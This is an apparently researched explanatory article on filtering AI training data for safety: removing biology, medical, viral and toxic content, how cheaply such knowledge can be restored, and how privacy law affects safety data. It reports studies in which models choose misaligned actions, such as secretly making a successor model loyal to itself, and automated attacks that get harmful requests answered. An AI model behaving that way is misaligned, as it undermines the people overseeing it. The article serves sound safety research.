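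Suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only fairly harmless subjects. Filtering should therefore work best against people who have neither the dangerous material nor the expertise to recognise it, and it offers little protection against a well-equipped laboratory.

The filter also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A chatbot with web search could look up information that its developer had filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find a page by searching can also read it without the model's help. This is only partly reassuring,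 because a model can explain a paper that its user would not have understood alone.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using supplied text, so the two methods work well together. Every combination failed when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text. The team also taught models false biology, hoping it would replace accurate knowledge, but this added no clear protection and often raised the models' scores on the biology test.

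### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a page because of a few dangerous sentences or keep those sentences to save the rest of the page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) judged each token separately. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show real dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology.

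A classifier marked the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages. In one version of the method, the model still read those tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, which worked better, a blank marker replaced them. Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

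For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It showed a slight loss in biology and no noticeable loss in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities.

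Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. They trained their chat models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction would not help with toxic text, which consists mostly of familiar words.

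### Confining knowledge or suppressing it

Any filter misses some text, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead let the model read everything but steered the unwanted knowledge into a small set of reserved weights. After training they set those weights to zero. During training, the treatment of each text depended on its label:

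| Label | Weights used for prediction | Weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

Once the reserved weights handle a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. The rest of the model learned as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. With an ordinary filter, leakage is 100% by definition.

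In a more realistic test, researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The reserved-weights method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Bringing the biology back took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations. It took just as much retraining after a strict filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but the reserved-weights method preserved more of the model's knowledge of those subjects.

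*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Each dual-use ability gets its own removable module, so a single training run yields several versions of a model. At sizes up to 5 billion weights, these versions closely matched models trained separately on filtered data.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then trained the model against part of it by taking one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. A model with 1.03 billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to regain the lost performance, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

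That is a twentyfold improvement, but on a very low figure. At about 20 training tokens per weight, 2.09 million tokens are roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining. Suppression also removed some useful knowledge. Compared with no filtering, it raised the model's loss by 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general questions, while filtering alone raised it by 0.44 and 0.03.

Reserved weights and suppression limit what the finished model knows, but they do not minimize data, because the developer must still keep the dangerous text and train on it.

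### Protein models

The GDPR doesn't cover the protein model described earlier, however dangerous the model is. Some developers of biological models already leave out risky data voluntarily. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open was built without a large set of viral proteins.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well filtering works by training models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The score measured how closely a model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

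Filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 in models with 3 billion weights. It also blocked most of the improvement that comes with size, but only for viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

Most of the average loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Scores for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they point out that no benchmark yet links scores like these to actual biological risk.

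The effect was also cheap to reverse. Further training on the missing proteins restored even the largest model's performance for less than $80 of computing time. Most of these proteins' sequences are in public databases, unlike the text that O'Brien and colleagues worry about.

### What changes with model size

All five approaches that researchers tested at several sizes worked better in larger models:

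| Method | Number of weights | Change from the smallest to the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | 61 million to 1.8 billion | The slowdown on medical text grew to about 7,000 |
| Reserved weights | 8 million to 64 million | Less unlabelled text leaked into the other weights |
| Removable modules | 50 million to 5 billion | The separation of dual-use abilities improved |
| Viral protein filter | 8 million to 3 billion | The loss on viral proteins grew |
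| Filtering with suppression | 113 million to 1.03 billion | The retraining needed rose from 3 to 20 times that after filtering alone |

As models grow, unfiltered ones improve quickly on the unwanted subject while filtered ones improve slowly, so the gap between them widens.

It is less clear whether the ignorance also becomes harder to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining to regain the knowledge, even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with filtering alone, the smallest model needed 130,000 tokens of retraining and the largest needed 100,000, although the largest had originally trained on about nine times as much text. On this evidence, a simple document filter for a language model doesn't become more durable as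 the model grows.

These results also may not hold for the largest commercial models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filters miss. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Several large developers say they filter pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

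### Why privacy law leaves this material in place

O'Brien and colleagues used papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to define the knowledge they wanted to filter out. A privacy filter run on one of these papers would remove almost none of the terms on their list of 6,178. Their biology filter would discard the whole paper but keep a private phone number in an online directory.

A biology filter selects text by what it explains, but data protection law applies only when the text contains information about identifiable people. The law's necessity test therefore doesn't require a developer to justify keeping text that explains dangerous biology but contains no personal data.

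Erasure requests would make little difference. The target set contained 24,453 papers. Even if 1,000 authors each had an entire paper deleted, rather than just their names removed, 96% of the set would remain. The requests would also come from authors who cared about their privacy, and their papers might not be the dangerous ones.

Of the general limits on data, website opt-outs probably come closest to removing dangerous material. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the share of tokens removed by opt-outs was about the same as the share of documents removed by the strong biology filter, but the opt-outs had only a small effect on biomedical knowledge. A limit's effect on a model's dangerous knowledge depends far more on which text it removes than on how much.

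### Restricting the biological data itself

Filtering by the developer fails if anyone can download the missing data and train the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to controlling data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the model got worse mostly on those families, so a model apparently needs data on a family to become good at predicting its proteins. Restricting data on the most dangerous families might work without making models much worse at the rest.

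Doni Bloomfield and other researchers proposed data controls in 2026, but it is unclear whether any government has taken them up. The controls would be most effective for unpublished data, because nobody can recall copies of sequences that are already public. They could slow down scientists who need to share virus data quickly during an outbreak.

### The cost to legitimate science

A model that knows little about viruses is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. Filtering can remove even basic medical knowledge, as when one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

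The usual proposal is to make two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted researchers. Developers can produce both from one training run by using reserved weights or removable modules. Rathi and Radford think a developer could also add the missing subject to a filtered model at reasonable cost. Shilov and colleagues are more doubtful because some evidence suggests that knowledge added after pretraining may not work as well as knowledge learned during it. Filtering also has the weakness that a model can still use sensitive information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest taking advantage of this by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

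All of these arrangements require the company to control access to the complete version and someone to decide which researchers to trust. They do not help scientists who rely on open-weight models, since everyone who downloads such a model gets the same weights. Those scientists lose the use of the removed knowledge, and whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the knowledge is.

### Filter errors

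The term search used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the target documents in a test, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. That proportion may be even lower on the open web. When the team added the classifier and removed only the flagged documents it scored as at least 50% likely to be targets, the share removed from the main pretraining data fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. The team therefore kept almost nine in ten of the flagged documents.

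Even a more cautious setting of the classifier mistakenly removed an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. Each loss is trivial, but a filter that deletes anything mentioning a pandemic could leave a model without knowledge of recent history. O'Brien and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce such errors.

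Dangerous documents that the filter misses are the more serious problem for safety. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but when Rathi and Radford did this, their models also got worse at everything else. Reserved weights tolerate missing labels better, but this has been shown only in very small models.

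### The same tools in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship. A filter that removes virology from training data can remove information about a massacre or an opposition party just as well. They describe filtering before training as the most expensive of these tools but also the most thorough, because a model cannot reveal information it never learned unless somebody supplies it later.

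Their examples come mainly from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out problematic information and compiling lists of sensitive keywords, a process similar to the first stage of the biology filter. The Communist Party's newspaper has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Some Western chatbots give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because the available Chinese text is already censored.

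Ball and Hackemann consider safeguards necessary and do not want the research to stop. They discuss several objections to their argument, including that governments that want to censor AI have other means, such as banning foreign models, and that courts in liberal democracies can stop some abuses. They answer that many countries have no such protection, and that in the United States the constitution might protect a private company that slants its own model.

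The strongest reply is that keyword filters are old and simple, so withholding biosecurity research would not deprive a censor of much. Newer methods could help censors more. Token filtering could cut references to an event out of otherwise ordinary pages, and suppression could make it harder for citizens to restore the missing knowledge in an open-weight model. Biology filters have a natural limit that political filters lack, because experts can say fairly precisely which knowledge helps someone make a weapon.

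Ball and Hackemann recommend more competition between models, standard tests for missing information, and disclosure of training methods and data, at least to independent auditors. However, publishing everything a filter removed would give attackers a ready-made collection of dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed documents for this reason. A developer could still publish the subjects it filters and the share of text it removes, and let auditors inspect the removed documents.

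## Testing whether removing harmful text makes a model less safe

Filtering virology out of the training data leaves a model ignorant of virology, which is what the developer wants. Filtering out abuse may be different, because a model needs some concept of abuse to avoid writing insults or to notice that a user wants help with harassment. Some researchers therefore argue that a model trained only on clean text is harder to make safe. If they are right, a law that removes text from training data could also make safety harder to achieve.

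The argument goes back to a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), that study found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Li and colleagues wanted to know how such filtering affects a finished system, after its developer has trained or steered it to be polite.

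### Why exposure might help

A model represents many concepts as directions in the long lists of numbers that its layers compute. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for slang. A developer who pushes the model away from toxicity then pushes it away from slang too, and its writing suffers.

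Li and colleagues first trained a tiny model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement towards the average. They inferred that a language model trained on very little abusive text would entangle the concept of abuse with other concepts, so later training could not suppress it without side effects.

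### The 4chan experiment

To test this on real text, Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion weights on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so a loss of clean text could not explain the results.

The more 4chan posts a model had trained on, the better it detected toxic statements. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations also separated toxic from harmless statements more accurately. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, but classifiers became highly accurate on more parts of the model. Steering uses these parts, shifting the activations of 30 of them away from the toxic direction while the model writes.

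The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column is the model's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
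| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one without steering but less toxic with steering, at every strength. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's.

This comparison makes the 4chan model look slightly better than it is, because the same steering strength did more damage to its writing. Strong steering cut the probability that the 4chan model typically gave to the correct next token by almost half. A fairer comparison is between models with similar loss, such as the clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target minorities and other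 groups, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Most developers don't use steering to make a chatbot polite. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on example answers, the 4chan data hardly helped (37.6 on ToxiGen, against 39.3 for the clean model). It helped more when they trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, a method closer to commercial practice (27.5 against 38.9). In a separate test, an automated attack using 200 harmful requests succeeded on 92 of them against the steered clean model and 77 against the steered 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance.

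The experiment therefore gives the claim real but limited support. It used small models and measured offensive language with an automatic tool. It also did not test an ordinary web crawl, which lies somewhere between filtered text and a mixture with 10% 4chan.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) treated the harmful text in a 600-billion-token dataset before training and cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, from 38.8% to 8.4%. This result appears to contradict Li and colleagues, but deletion was only one of the measures in *Safety Pretraining*, and it did not produce the improvement.

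Classifiers gave every document a score from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. Documents with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then articles that teach the same moral lesson. Finally, the team inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure drops the continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

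Maini and colleagues added these measures one at a time to models with 1.7 billion weights. All the models had the same safety training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
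| Plus warning tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Deleting harmful text raised the attack success rate by five points. Every change that lowered the rate replaced the deleted text with something else. The two papers are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues kept raw abuse in the data and steered the model away from it afterwards, while Maini and colleagues kept the subject matter and added labels and context, and both teams got worse results when they only left the material out.

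Immediately after safety training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests, whatever its pretraining data. The models differed only after fine-tuning on mathematics had weakened their refusals. Removing harmful text may therefore matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, and less for a chatbot whose developer can repeat the safety training after each change.

Filter errors may also account for some of the five points. One classifier the team rejected gave a student's article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4 for "potential radiation exposure". The combination they chose still flagged too much, which removed harmless text from the "safe" dataset as well. The model trained on that dataset averaged almost the same on general tests as the one trained on unfiltered data (42.7% and 42.8%), so the damage to question answering seen in the 2023 study did not reappear.

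Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including five of the same researchers, followed this up in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added the rewritten documents and refusals. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained on safe text throughout was the least safe, and those that started the additions at 20% or 60% were the safest. With the search procedure, starting the additions immediately was best. The comparison did not include a model trained on unfiltered text, so it confirms that the additions help but does not show that deleting harmful text is worse than leaving it in.

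Rewriting also has drawbacks. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting toxic passages made models much less toxic and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. But the rewritten text was blander and sometimes lost the sarcasm or emotional force of the original.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering behaviour

Filtering out biology papers produced lasting ignorance in *Deep Ignorance*, but filtering out abuse does not produce lasting politeness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against harmful abilities in broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between whole fields of science and tendencies such as toxicity. These reviews are not independent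 confirmation, because both rely on the 4chan paper for the point about behaviour and Stephen Casper worked on both.

There is good reason to expect the difference, though. A person who wants to grow a dangerous virus needs many specific facts, and a model that never learned them cannot easily work them out. An insult needs only ordinary words and some idea of what hurts people, and a model can learn both from novels and news reports. A toxicity filter leaves both in the training data but removes the clearest examples of what people regard as abuse.

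A model without virology knowledge is safe because it cannot answer questions on the subject, but a model that can produce insults must detect and withhold them to be safe.

Rathi and Radford's medical filtering experiment fits this explanation. Their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Telling abuse from banter between friends is a similarly fine distinction.

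The line between knowledge and behaviour is not sharp. Casper and colleagues point out that filtering has also failed to give lasting protection on some narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Texts about AI

The web also contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such texts influence how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. For one version, they removed nearly all of this material, which cut the data by about 9%. For two others, they added synthetic texts about AI systems that behave badly or well, equal to about 1% of the data.

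The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The synthetic texts covered situations like those in one part of the test but not the other. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

| Training data | Situations the synthetic texts covered | Other situations |
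|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without texts about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added texts about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Deletion made the model safer here, contrary to the claim about abuse, but adding good examples worked much better. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so they resemble the rewritten documents in *Safety Pretraining*. Even after fine-tuning, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model (9% versus 34% when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless). The model with extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered model after fine-tuning, which fits the theory that exposure to unwanted behaviour makes it easier to train away.

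Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their training runs, and choosing between two written options is a weak test of how a model would act. Adding the good examples also lowered scores on general tests by two to four points.

Results from studies of fine-tuning data are just as mixed. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) mixed 100 examples of flattering business advice into 900 ordinary conversations. Removing the examples that a forecast had marked as risky reduced the resulting misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, while deleting a random half of the data did not help. But in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), deleting the harmful actions from synthetic records of AI agents did not remove the bad tendency, which seemed to be spread through the whole dataset. The effect of deleting harmful text therefore depends on what models learn from that text and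 from the text that remains.

### What privacy rules remove

All these experiments removed or added whole kinds of content. Complying with privacy rules mostly means removing personal details, which developers treat as a separate job. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists scrubbing sensitive personal information separately from filtering sexual content.

If a forum post insults a woman, gives her phone number and urges readers to call her at night, a privacy filter replaces her name and number with placeholders but leaves the insult and the call for harassment. The model therefore has just as much abuse to learn from. Identifiers are also a tiny share of web text, while the 4chan experiment changed the training mixture by 5% or more at a time.

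In Rathi and Radford's refusal test, blanking out words worked better than dropping documents, which also favours redacting pages over deleting them. The test covered medicine rather than abuse, so this is only weak evidence.

The evidence gives little reason to think ordinary redaction makes a model less safe. Broader privacy measures are more of a concern. A developer that avoids forums and social networks because they are full of personal data will also exclude many examples of everyday abuse from its training data. A literal ban on sensitive data could remove posts that attack named people for their religion or ethnicity. Erasure requests from victims of abuse would also remove such posts, but probably too few to matter.

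Even then, the developer could replace the missing text. The refusal dialogues in *Safety Pretraining* include requests to violate someone's privacy, and such dialogues work just as well with an invented victim. But Maini and colleagues generated theirs from real harmful web pages, so a developer who copies the method first needs lawful access to such pages.

### An experiment on privacy and safety

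None of these studies removed personal data and then measured safety. A direct test would train five versions of a model on the same web text:

| Version | Change to the training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Baseline |
| B | Placeholders replace personal details | Measures the effect of redaction |
| C | Pages with details about private individuals are missing | Measures the effect of deleting pages |
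| D | As many random pages of similar length and type are missing | Shows whether any effect in C comes merely from losing text |
| E | Toxic pages are missing, personal details remain | Shows whether the test can detect the effect of removing abuse |

Each version would train on the same number of tokens and then go through the same safety training and harmless fine-tuning. The researchers would measure how well each version recognises abuse, how often it refuses harmful requests (such as finding a stranger's address), and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones (such as explaining how to contact a local councillor). They would also check whether it reveals private phone numbers.

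If B were less safe than A, the claim would also apply to ordinary privacy filters. If B matched A but C did worse than D, deleting pages would be the problem, and developers could avoid it by redacting instead. If E were no different from A, the experiment would probably be too weak to support any conclusion.

If attacks succeed around 40% of the time, the test would need about 1,500 harmful requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The researchers should also train each version several times, because results can vary by chance between training runs.

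*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. The processor time they need depends mostly on their size. A training run in the 4chan experiment took at most 192 processor-hours, so three runs of each of the five versions would take under 2,900. One run at the size Tice and colleagues used takes about 20,000 processor-hours.

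The smallest models could show whether redaction makes a model's concept of abuse less distinct, but they may be too weak for a good test of refusals. Models like those in *Safety Pretraining*, which have 1.7 billion weights and were trained on far more text, would suit that test better. If a developer tells an authority that redacting phone numbers would make its chatbot less safe, the developer could reasonably start by testing versions A and B.

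## Securing lawful access to the data that safety work needs

Beyond the claim about toxic text, some companies argue that data minimization in general leaves developers without the data they need to make AI safe. Google makes this argument in *GDPR & AI* (2025), a submission in the German parliament's lobby register. The author's name appears in a separate record, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), which shows that Google Germany sent the paper to the Federal Ministry of Finance on 4 March 2025.

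Google writes that developers need large datasets to make models good, to reduce bias and "for ensuring model safety", but cites no study. Its one concrete example, also unsourced, is a filter meant to remove a certain identifier that also removed numerical coordinates the model needed to understand geometry. The example is plausible, since the phone number filter that Subramani and colleagues tested also caught a lot of harmless text. But it doesn't show that the filter's mistakes made a model less safe.

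The same paper says that personal data is typically a small fraction of training data. If so, removing it hardly shrinks the dataset. Google makes a stronger argument about the content of the data, for instance that a model would represent minorities less accurately if developers removed every reference to religion or ethnicity. That argument depends on which data is missing, so it has to be tested for each kind of data and each safety task.

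Three kinds of data matter most here: sensitive data for finding bias, user conversations for detecting misuse, and images that are illegal to possess. Different laws restrict each of them.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

To check whether its credit model wrongly rejects people from an ethnic minority more often than others, a bank has to know the ethnicity of at least some borrowers. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this problem as a clash between non-discrimination law, which forbids the bank to discriminate, and data protection law, which may prevent it from using the data it needs to find out whether it does. Sex and age are not special categories under Article 9, so the bank can test for those biases on an ordinary legal ground such as legitimate interest.

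Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, which include credit scoring systems, and requires developers to look for bias in that data. Article 10(5) created an exception that allowed them to use sensitive data for this purpose where strictly necessary. The exception did not cover most chatbots, or companies that use a system somebody else developed. Google asked for it to cover all AI systems and models.

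Lawmakers have since granted most of that request. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends the exception to other AI systems and models and to the companies that use them. Its example is risk-scoring tools for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from getting a public service. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and is separate from the GDPR amendments still under negotiation.

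The Commission had also wanted to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in January 2026, as National Law Review reported. Lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The exception is now in Article 4a of the EU AI Act. It applies only if developers cannot effectively detect and correct bias using other data, including synthetic data. The developer must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected and record why it was needed. The ban on sharing protects borrowers but also makes it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the bank's test.

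### How many people the bank must ask

Suppose the bank runs its model on past borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have wrongly rejected 15% of those in the minority and 10% of the others, a gap of five percentage points. Because the bank knows the ethnicity of only some borrowers, its estimate of the gap has a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group whose ethnicity the bank knows. The factor 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 people in the larger group, the results are:

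| Minority borrowers with known ethnicity | Margin of error (points) | Plausible size of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.7 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 1.8 to 8.2 |
| 100 | 7.0 | −2.0 to 12.0 |
| 50 | 9.9 | −4.9 to 14.9 |

With 500 people, the bank can be fairly confident that the model treats the minority worse, but with 100 it can't rule out that the model slightly favours them. The formula is only approximate for a group as small as 50, but it is good enough to show the problem.

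The calculation also helps to decide how much data is strictly necessary. If the bank and the authority agree on a margin of three points, about 570 minority borrowers are enough, and the bank would struggle to justify recording the ethnicity of 2,000. If only 2,000 of the bank's past borrowers belong to the minority, 570 is more than a quarter of them. For a minority of 20,000, it would be less than 3%. The same test therefore intrudes on a larger share of a smaller group.

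Article 4a allows the bank to use this data but does not oblige anyone to supply it. If one in twenty of the 2,000 minority borrowers answers a voluntary question about ethnicity, the bank gets 100 answers, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Relaxing the GDPR further would not remove this loss of precision, because it comes from people's choices.

The bank could guess ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, but that doesn't avoid Article 9, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact may itself count as sensitive. Wrong guesses also make bias look smaller. If 30% of the people assigned to the minority belong to the larger group, the measured gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3.5.

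Invented applicants are a better alternative for some tests. The bank can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. A chatbot developer can do the same with invented CVs, and often needs no data about real people's ethnicity to test for this kind of bias. But the method can miss bias that works through real patterns of income, housing and employment. To detect that bias, the bank needs data about actual borrowers.

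### User conversations kept for safety

A chatbot developer may want to keep conversations to detect people who misuse the service and to train safeguards, such as classifiers that recognise dangerous requests. The GDPR doesn't prohibit either use. Article 5(1)(e) lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, but it doesn't set a fixed period.

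Developers can usually rely on legitimate interest to monitor for misuse, as they can to detect fraud. The 2026 regulation also lists abuse detection among the safeguards that can stop an AI system from generating illegal intimate images, provided that developers comply with privacy law. A data protection authority would therefore find it hard to argue that such monitoring is illegitimate in principle.

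Purpose limitation restricts what else the developer can do with the logs. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a company that wants to reuse data must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people and what safeguards exist. Checking a conversation for misuse is closely related to running the chatbot, but training the company's next general model on every conversation is much less so. A developer who kept the logs "for safety" would need a separate justification for that training.

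Conversations about suicide are a harder case. A developer needs examples to teach a chatbot to recognise users in danger, but these conversations often contain health data, which Article 9 protects. Article 4a covers only bias, and the Council's draft exception for leftover sensitive data would not suit a developer who collects such conversations deliberately. The developer could ask for explicit consent, but someone in a crisis is poorly placed to consider the request. Developers could replace some of this data with invented conversations written with clinicians, though these may miss how people actually express distress.

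Companies have chosen very different retention periods. Their published policies for consumer chatbots in late 2025 were:

| Company | Ordinary conversations | Conversations kept for safety or review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting them; up to 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 2 years if flagged for a violation, and up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
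| OpenAI | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting them | Longer where security or legal duties require it |
| Google | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them |

The GDPR applies to all three companies in Europe, so it can't explain these differences. It also doesn't require a company to delete a flagged conversation after 30 days if the company can show why it needs to keep it longer.

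Short retention could make some misuse harder to detect. Suppose somebody asks one suspicious question about a toxin every three weeks. If the developer deletes everything after 30 days, it never holds more than two of the questions at once, and each may look innocent on its own. The developer could notice the pattern without keeping every conversation if it stored the date, the account and the type of warning, and kept the full text only of flagged messages.

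There is little public evidence on how much misuse developers would miss if they kept messages for less time. A developer could measure this from its own records by counting how many confirmed cases it would have missed without messages older than 30 days, 90 days or a year. The results would form a curve like the bank's learning curve, and an authority could ask for it before accepting a two-year retention period.

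### Studying logs without reading them

Developers can also learn from conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The tool then groups similar summaries, describes each group and discards groups with too few users. A final check removes descriptions that still reveal something private. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

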